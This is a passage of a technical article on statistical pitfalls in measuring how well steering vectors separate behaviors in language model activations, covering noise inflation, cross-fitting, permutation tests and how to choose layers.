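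A single dominant direction lowers the ratio sharply. If one direction accounts for 10% of the total variance, the ratio cannot exceed 100, no matter how evenly the other 90% is spread. The value of 5.7 is therefore a worst case. A model whose activations vary mostly along a few directions will have much less inflation.

Measuring the ratio takes some care, because a small sample makes it look too low. With n examples from one class, the estimate is roughly

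1 / (1/PR + 1/n)

For 4,096 equally varying dimensions and 250 examples, the estimated ratio is about 236. Using 236 in the inflation formula would predict a d_a of 1.4 instead of 5.7. A researcher can correct the estimate by subtracting 1/n from its reciprocal, but the correction is unreliable when the true ratio is much larger than n.

### What pairing changes

The derivation assumes independent examples, but the two activations in a contrastive pair share a prompt. Subtracting one class average from the other therefore cancels whatever the prompts contribute to both, which makes the random error in the steering vector smaller.

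Suppose the two activations in a pair have a correlation of ρ in every direction. The expected squared length of the error falls to 2(1 − ρ) tr(Σ)/n. The spread within each class does not change, so

d_a ≈ √(2(1 − ρ) · PR/n)

With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for a participation ratio of 50, and from 5.7 to 2.6 for 4,096 equally varying dimensions. The reduction is smaller for free-text pairs because their two responses differ more.

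Answer letters have the opposite effect. If one activation in a pair ends in A, the other ends in B, so their correlation along the letter direction is close to −1 and the error in that direction is larger than it would be with independent examples. The increase is limited to that one direction. If only the letter varied, a typical chance imbalance among 250 pairs would produce a d_a of about 0.13, and balancing the letters exactly would remove it.

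### Estimating the noise in published vectors

Braun's data contain enough information to estimate how much of a steering vector is error. Let r be the expected squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the true difference. On new data drawn from the same source, the class means lie at about ±1/(1 + r) on the κ axis instead of ±1. The spread is about the same as in the training data, so

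training d_a / d_a on new data ≈ 1 + r

In Braun's check of how many pairs a stable vector needs, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector for most datasets. The comparison is somewhat generous because the 150 pairs are part of the 500. If r is the ratio for 250 pairs, it is 250r/150 for 150 pairs and 250r/500 for 500 pairs, and allowing for the overlap gives

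cosine² ≈ (1 + 0.5r) / (1 + 1.67r)

A cosine of 0.95 implies that r is about 0.10. So for most of Braun's datasets, d_a is at most about 10% higher on the training data than it would be on new data.

The vectors for less steerable datasets converged more slowly, so fitting the direction to the same data probably inflates d_a most where d_a is lowest. This inflation is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation Braun found between d_a and steerability, even though the activations have 16 times as many dimensions as there are pairs.

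### More dimensions than examples

Inflation is much worse for directions that a classifier chooses. Braun's LDA and logistic regression directions came from only 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly if its 4,096 weights and constant give every positive activation a score of +1 and every negative one a score of −1. These conditions form 1,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns, and a solution exists unless the activations are linearly dependent.

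The same argument works for any other labeling of the 1,000 activations, including a random one. Along the resulting direction, each class collapses to a single point, which statisticians call data piling, so the standard deviations are zero and d_a is infinite. Even with about 8,200 points in 4,096 dimensions, half of all possible labelings are linearly separable.

Braun found clear separation along both directions, but this does not show that the model represents the behavior, because the same methods could have separated randomly labeled activations. Braun points out that d_a along these directions was still lower for the less steerable datasets. But an exact solution would make d_a infinite, so the finite values probably depend on regularization and other details of the fitting software. To tell whether such a direction separates the behavior, one has to test it on new activations.

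The difference in means has no weights to adjust, so it can't fit the training data this closely. LDA rescales the activations by their covariance, so directions with very little variance count as much as the others. How much LDA inflates the separation therefore depends on the full number of dimensions, while for the difference in means it depends on the participation ratio. Hai and Li warn against trusting any raw separation when there are more dimensions than examples, and the warning applies most strongly to methods that rescale as LDA does.

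### Cross-fitting

The usual remedy, cross-fitting, is to estimate the direction on one part of the data and measure separation on another. Hai and Li split their data in half and estimate the mean difference in each half. They multiply one estimate by the inverse covariance matrix and take the dot product of the result with the other estimate. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages zero and only the true difference remains. In the test with no true separation, cross-fitting averaged over four random splits reduced the estimate from 3.24 to 0.50, which is well within sampling error of zero. When the data had many dimensions relative to the number of examples, the median error across true separations was 8% with cross-fitting and 75% without it.

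To cross-fit d_a for a steering vector, a researcher can divide the pairs into ten groups, compute the vector from nine of them, and project the activations in the remaining group onto it. The estimate is the average of the ten d_a values obtained by holding out each group in turn. The researcher should compute d_a separately for each group because the scale of κ depends on the vector, which changes each time. The researcher should also keep the sign of d_a, so that chance separations in the wrong direction cancel those in the right one.

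Both members of a pair have to stay in the same group. If the positive activation for a prompt is used to build the vector while its negative partner is in the test group, the vector points slightly toward the content of that prompt. The negative partner then scores too high, which makes the estimated separation too low.

Neuroscientists who decode brain images also have few examples, often a few hundred images with many more measurements in each. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, compared ways of splitting such data. They recommend many random splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the examples, because holding out one example at a time gives unstable estimates. Even so, the typical confidence interval for a decoder's accuracy was about 10%. They also advise against using the test data to tune the decoder. Likewise, a steering researcher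 who picks the layer with the highest d_a has to do so without the data used for the final estimate.

Cross-fitting measures separation along the estimated vector rather than the unknown true direction. This is an advantage here because the researcher will add the estimated vector to the model.

### The permutation test

Another approach is to keep the in-sample d_a and find out how large it would be by chance. The direction-projection-permutation test, or DiProPerm, does this for any linear direction. Allmon, Marron and Hudgens (2020), in *diproperm*, describe the steps:

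1. Fit a direction that separates the two classes.
2. Project the data onto it and compute a measure of separation.
3. Shuffle the class labels, fit a new direction to the shuffled data, and compute the measure again.
4. Repeat the shuffling, typically 1,000 times, and find the share of shuffled values that are at least as large as the original.

That share is the p-value. The test is exact, so it limits the false alarm rate for any sample size and any distribution shape. Allmon and colleagues' software includes the difference in means as one of its directions.

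One example uses 50 mushrooms with 112 recorded features. A classifier separated the edible ones from the rest without error, but this alone would prove little because there are more features than mushrooms. Shuffling the labels gave distances of around 0.4 between the projected means, and only 5% exceeded 0.68. The real labels gave a distance above 2, so the two kinds of mushroom do differ.

A permutation test must fit a new direction after every shuffle. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026), who did not write the steering thesis, simulated tests on language model probes. When the two sets of texts did not differ, resampling the examples while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe. Refitting the probe may not be enough, however. The paper's test also subtracted a baseline estimated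 from the data, and the only significant result changed from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in that baseline. A steering researcher who reports the best of 22 layers should likewise repeat the choice of layer after each shuffle.

For contrastive pairs, the shuffle must swap labels within randomly chosen pairs. Shuffling labels freely across all activations would ignore the pairing and make the chance values too large. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, free shuffling would produce a typical d_a of 0.6 when the true inflation is 0.3.

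The shuffled values also give a rough correction without the participation ratio. If the original d_a is 2.1 and the shuffled values average 0.63, the true separation is about √(2.1² − 0.63²), or 2.0. However, a small p-value shows only that the classes differ, and they could differ in length or topic instead of the behavior.

### Predicted and observed agreement

Hundia and colleagues' check on individual answers can test whether in-sample d_a holds up on new data. If the scores are normal with equal spread, a true d_a of 2 means the sign of κ is right for 84% of examples. Survival instinct and sycophancy had maximum d_a values between 1.7 and 2.5, but the sign of κ agreed with the model's answers at close to chance level.

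Their measure of agreement, the Matthews correlation coefficient, depends on how common each kind of answer is. After steering, 37 to 41 of the 50 test answers for these two behaviors showed the behavior. With 40 such answers and a true d_a of 2, the expected coefficient is about 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.11. The six observed values averaged 0.15, too far below 0.60 for sampling error to explain.

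Inflation would explain why agreement failed for these behaviors and not for the others. An average coefficient of 0.15 corresponds to a d_a of about 0.5 on new data. For d_a to fall from 2 in training to 0.5 on new data, error would have to add 3 to the square of the training value. The same error would barely affect a behavior with a training d_a of 5. Its d_a on new data would be 4.4, high enough for the sign of κ to be right about 99% of the time. Hundia and colleagues found almost perfect agreement for the three behaviors with a d_a of at least 5.

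In all six cases, agreement was also lower at the layer with the highest d_a than at the best layer for steering, where it was between 0.31 and 0.53. Inflation could produce this pattern too, because picking the highest of 22 in-sample values favors layers where error raises d_a the most.

But this explanation requires an implausible amount of error. Error would have to make up three quarters of the vector's squared length, compared with less than a tenth for most of Braun's datasets. With 300 pairs, the participation ratio would have to be 450 if the paired activations were independent, and 2,250 if they had a correlation of 0.8. The newer models might have noisier vectors than Llama 2, but they would have to be much noisier.

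A shift between training text and generated text is not an obvious explanation either, at least for multiple choice. As in training, the researchers recorded the test activations at the answer letter, without steering. The model generated only a single letter, which also appeared in the training examples. A general shift would probably have affected the other three behaviors too.

The mix of examples did change, however, because training includes every question with both answers, while the test includes it only with the answer the steered model chose. Steering may fail mostly on questions where the negative answer has the higher κ, the reverse of the usual order. If d_a is 2 and the scores in a pair are independent, about 8% of questions are like this. Even if the model gave the negative answer to all of them, the expected coefficient would fall only from 0.60 to about 0.53. The drop could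 be larger if the remaining negative answers mostly end in the same letter and that letter raises κ.

In free text, a shift is the better explanation. The highest d_a for averaged responses was 6.9. For error alone to produce that from 128 independent pairs, the participation ratio would have to be about 3,000, close to the full number of dimensions. The training responses came from a model instructed to play a character who shows the behavior or its opposite, while the test responses came from a steered model without that instruction, so the two sets could easily differ in style and content.

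For multiple choice, a researcher could distinguish the explanations by filling in both answers to each of the 50 test questions and computing d_a along the existing vector. A value near 0.5 would point to inflation, while a value near 2 would mean that the separation is real and that the poor agreement comes from which answers the steered model chooses.

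## How violated assumptions change the ranking of behaviors and layers

Violated assumptions can change the ranking of behaviors or layers when the candidates differ in the shape of their score distributions or the amount of error in their vectors.

### When the ranking survives

Suppose the negative scores have the same distribution shape for every behavior, as do the positive scores, and the behaviors differ only in how far apart the two distributions are, relative to their spread. Then d_a, AUC and the hit rate at any fixed false-alarm rate all rank the behaviors in the same order, even if the distributions are skewed, heavy-tailed or unequally wide. A larger distance raises d_a. It also moves every positive score up relative to every negative one, which raises AUC and the hit rate.

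Violated assumptions can make an absolute threshold on d_a unreliable. Suppose a researcher steers a behavior only if adding the vector at λ = 1 leaves at most 16% of the negatives below the midpoint. With normal scores of equal spread, that requires a d_a of at least 2. If every behavior had the spreads of the earlier dataset with wide negatives, it would require 2.65. Behaviors with d_a values of 1, 2 and 3 would then leave 35%, 22% and 13% below the midpoint, instead of 31%, 16% and 7%. Their order is the same, but a cutoff of 2 would accept the second behavior, which misses the 16% target. A cutoff that works in one model may therefore fail in another, even if d_a ranks the behaviors correctly in both.

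### When the spreads differ between behaviors

If the midpoint decides the model's answer, the share of negatives left behind depends on the distance between the means in units of the negatives' own standard deviation. With r as the SD ratio, that distance is

(μ₊ − μ₋)/σ₋ = d_a · √((1 + 1/r²)/2)

When r is 1, this value equals d_a. It is 15% lower than d_a when r is 1.5 and 27% higher when r is 0.67. Differences of this size can reverse a ranking, as in the following three hypothetical behaviors with normally distributed scores.

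| d_a | SD ratio | AUC | Negatives left below the midpoint at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 13% |

The behavior with the highest d_a responds worst to steering. Only the SD ratio reveals this problem. AUC gives the same misleading order as d_a, because d_a determines AUC when the scores are normal.

Small differences in spread matter much less. An SD ratio between 0.88 and 1.13 changes the distance by 7% at most.

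### Two behaviors that swap places

Clusters can make d_a and AUC rank behaviors differently. For example, behaviors A and B could both have negative scores that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For A, 60% of the positive scores come from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the other 40% come from the same distribution as the negatives. For B, all the positive scores come from a normal distribution with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 1.

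Behavior A's positives have a mean of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and a variance of 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 4² = 4.84, so

d_a = 2.4 / √((1 + 4.84)/2) = 1.40

For behavior A, the 60% of positives in the upper cluster score above a random negative 99.8% of the time, and the other 40% do so half the time, so the AUC is 0.6 × 0.998 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Behavior B has a d_a of 1.30 and an AUC of 0.82. A therefore ranks above B by d_a but below it by AUC.

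Which behavior is easier to steer depends on whether the researcher wants a larger average effect or fewer questions that move the wrong way. Suppose the researcher pushes activations the same distance for both behaviors, and each question responds in proportion to the gap between its own positive and negative scores. The average gap is 2.4 for A and 1.3 for B, so steering A has an average effect 85% larger. But questions with a negative gap move the wrong way, and these are more common in A.

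| | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| d_a | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average gap | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Questions that move the wrong way, if the scores in a pair are independent | 20% | 18% |
| Same, if the noise in a pair has a correlation of 0.8 | 20% | 2% |

With independent scores, the share that moves the wrong way is 1 minus the AUC. Correlated noise cancels within a pair, which almost eliminates the problem for B. This cancellation doesn't help with the 40% of A's questions that have no real gap, because half of them still fall on the wrong side of zero by chance. A is the better choice for the largest average shift, and B is better for keeping anti-steerable examples few. Counting the pairs in which the positive scores below its partner measures reliability more directly than either index.

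This answer depends on the assumption about how questions respond to steering. That assumption has some support, since Bhattarai and Alhanai found that steering works better when the differences within pairs agree with the vector. If every question instead responded equally, the 40% without a gap would not hinder steering. Adding the full vector would then leave 12% of the negatives below the midpoint for A and 26% for B, so A would be better in both respects.

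The two indices disagree about whether behavior A ranks above a normal, equal-variance behavior only when that behavior's d_a is between 1.18 and 1.40. With 250 scores per class, the standard error of each d_a is about 0.1, so a researcher could not reliably tell A from B by d_a. The range is wider when fewer examples lack the concept. If 90% of the positives, rather than 60%, were centered at 4, d_a would be 2.75 and the range would be 2.30 to 2.75. Extreme scores cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, they lowered d_a by two thirds but barely changed AUC.

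### A layer that wins because of noise

A layer can also rank too high because its vector contains more error. With 250 independent examples per class and no true signal, a layer with a participation ratio of 40 has a training d_a of about 0.57, and a layer with a ratio of 160 has one of about 1.13. AUC is also inflated, to about 0.66 and 0.79 respectively.

Adding a real signal does not necessarily restore the order:

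| | Participation ratio 40 | Participation ratio 160 |
|---|---|---|
| True separation | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| d_a on the training data | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| d_a on new data | 1.92 | 1.52 |

The training data favor the layer with more dimensions, although the other layer is clearly better on new data. This reversal can happen only when the two layers have similar true separations. The noisier layer needs a true separation of at least 1.74 to overtake a layer with a separation of 2, and at least 4.90 to overtake one with a separation of 5. When the activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the 1.74 minimum rises to 1.95. The risk of a reversal is therefore greatest for weakly separated behaviors with poorly matched texts.

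Selecting single neurons leads to even larger drops in d′ on new data. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris. In a representative model, the selected neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose them and about 2 on new data, where several concepts did worse than made-up pseudo-concepts. The cause is similar for steering vectors, but these figures do not transfer to them, because picking the best of thousands of neurons is much more likely to produce a high d′ by chance than averaging is.

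Ranking candidates at one fixed layer can give a different order from ranking each at its best layer. Wu and colleagues steered five sizes of the Qwen3 model two thirds of the way through the layers and recorded the share of concepts that passed their tests. The smallest model tied for second, with 50%. When they instead used some concepts to select the layer and steering strength and tested on the rest, the smallest model came last, with 71%. Every model's best layer was about 80% of the way through. The second comparison also used a larger set of concepts, so the layer may not explain the whole change. Behaviors within one model could also change rank if their best layers differ.

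### False effects in psychology

In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein measured how often the wrong index makes two equally sensitive conditions look different. They ran 1,476 simulations of memory experiments, each repeated 10,000 times. Every simulated participant had the same evidence in both conditions, and only the criterion for calling an item "old" differed. Any significant difference in sensitivity was therefore false, and a valid index should produce one about 5% of the time.

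In one typical setting, evidence for new items had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and evidence for old items had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.25. With the criterion at c, the equal-variance formula gives

d′ = (1 − c)/1.25 + c = 0.8 + 0.2c

Moving the criterion by 0.5 changed d′ by only 0.1, but with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, the difference was significant in every repetition. Collecting more data made the error worse because it gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

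In simulations, d′ had the correct 5% error rate when the two distributions were normal with equal variance. The error rate for d_a, which used an SD ratio estimated from confidence ratings, stayed near 5% for normal distributions whether or not the variances were equal. It rose to about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials, which made the estimated SD ratio less accurate. It also usually exceeded 5% with rectangular distributions, so allowing for unequal variance did not correct for non-normality.

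The second part of *Stop using d′ and start using da* repeated the test with 960 real participants. They studied two lists of words and took a memory test after each. Exactly half the words in each test were old, but the participants read beforehand that either fewer or more than half would be. The instructions moved the share of "old" answers from 41% to 60%. The researchers then divided the participants at random into experiments of various sizes, 5,000 times for each size, and counted the false effects.

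| Participants per experiment | d′ | d_a | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.8% | 4.7% | 14.3% |
| 48 | 23.7% | 6.1% | 27.0% |
| 96 | 45.4% | 8.9% | 51.8% |
| 192 | 79.0% | 14.6% | 85.5% |

The 5,000 divisions all reuse the same 960 people, so they provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 separate samples would. Levi and colleagues attribute the rise in d_a's error rate to imprecise SD ratios. A small real difference in memory between the conditions could also explain the rise, since Levi and colleagues judged the conditions equally sensitive by comparing average ROC curves. Neither possibility explains why d′ did so much worse than d_a on the same answers.

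An index whose assumptions don't fit the data can also misrank individuals. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, analyzed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. The average d′ was 1.85, compared with a d_a of 1.43 based on confidence ratings. The excess correlated with the strictness of a person's criterion (0.59 on average), so ranking people by d′ would favor those with stricter criteria. Unequal variance may not explain the whole gap. Miyoshi and colleagues note that confidence ratings often carry less information than the standard model predicts, which lowers d_a.

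### What carries over to observed scores

These false effects arise only when a measure depends on a response criterion, and d_a computed from projected scores does not. The problem returns if a researcher applies the equal-variance formula to the model's answers, as Dong and colleagues did for tool use, or to a monitor's hits and false alarms at one threshold. The success of d_a in memory research is no reason to prefer it to AUC for projected scores, because neither measure depends on a criterion there.

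Another error does carry over, because it comes from the scale of the index. *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity* (Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues, 2018) simulated two groups that each performed a task under two conditions. The simulations contained no interaction, meaning that the condition mattered equally for both groups, and they kept the criterion neutral throughout. Each setting had 1,000 datasets.

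False interactions between group and condition were common when the evidence was normal with equal variance and both factors had large effects. With 24 participants per group, they appeared about 70% of the time when performance was measured by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and about 80% of the time when it was measured by A′. The error rate for equal-variance d′ could exceed 80% with 48 participants per group when the data came from a model in which people either detect an item with certainty or guess. Error rates stayed near 5% when group and condition had small effects or none. Near-perfect performance caused false interactions even with the correct index, because the better group had no room to improve.

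The same disagreement occurs between d_a and AUC, even if all scores are normally distributed. Suppose a new way of writing prompts raises d_a from 1 to 2 for one behavior and from 3 to 4 for another. The two gains are equal in d_a, but AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.92 for the first behavior and from 0.983 to 0.998 for the second, so the first gain is 11 times as large in AUC. Both indices put the four values in the same order, so a researcher can use either one to choose the most separable behavior. But whether the new prompts seem to help one behavior more than the other depends on the index.

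Some interactions between behavior and layer don't depend on the scale. If one behavior separates best at layer 12 and another at layer 20, those layers will still be best under any index that preserves the order of the values. It is therefore safer to claim that behaviors have different best layers than to claim that the choice of layer matters more for one of them.

The choice of measurement scale can also change whether a steering trend is significant. Wu and colleagues found that steering seemed to work better in larger models when they added vectors at their original lengths, used a fixed layer and strength, and measured the probability of the target's first token. Replacing that probability with the difference in log-probability between a target and a control concept made the trend non-significant. When they also corrected the vector lengths and the choice of layer, the estimated trend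 rose from 0.22 to 0.31 per doubling of model size, but its confidence interval became much wider. The trend is therefore uncertain, but these results don't show that the original measurements created it.

### A procedure for choosing layers

The order of the following steps matters, because error in the vector can distort every later check.

1. Hold out data. Set some pairs aside for the final steering test and cross-fit the vector on the rest, using the same split at every layer and keeping both members of a pair together. If d_a falls much more at some layers than at others when the scores come from held-out pairs, noise was affecting the ranking.

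2. Plot the positive and negative scores separately on the same axis for each leading layer. For behavior A, the plot would show a second group of positives directly over the negatives. Extreme scores are also easy to see, and the researcher should check whether a few texts cause them.

3. Compute the SD ratio. If it is similar at all the leading layers, d_a can rank them. If it differs, the distance between the means in units of the negatives' standard deviation is more relevant, because steering toward the behavior starts from the negatives. Resampling whole pairs shows whether the differences between layers exceed sampling error.

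4. Compare the AUC with Φ(d_a/√2). For behavior A these are 0.80 and 0.84, while for B both are 0.82. With 250 normal scores per class and separation at about this level, sampling error rarely creates a gap of more than 0.01. A larger gap means that the shape of the distributions is affecting d_a, but close agreement does not rule out unequal spread.

5. Look for clusters, starting with known labels such as the answer letter, the topic or the wording of the prompt. Then count the pairs in which the positive has the lower score. If many positives lie among the negatives, the researcher should read those texts. Some may not show the behavior at all and can be removed, while others may show a different form of it that needs its own vector.

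6. Confirm by steering at the few best layers, since even a correct ranking by separability says little about what later layers do with the vector. The researcher should try several strengths, because Wu and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the push gets stronger. They set the strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer, which makes layers easier to compare. They also required that random directions of the same length have no such effect. The researcher can then choose the layer and strength on one set of questions, and use the pairs set aside at the start to measure both the average change and the share of questions that move the wrong way.
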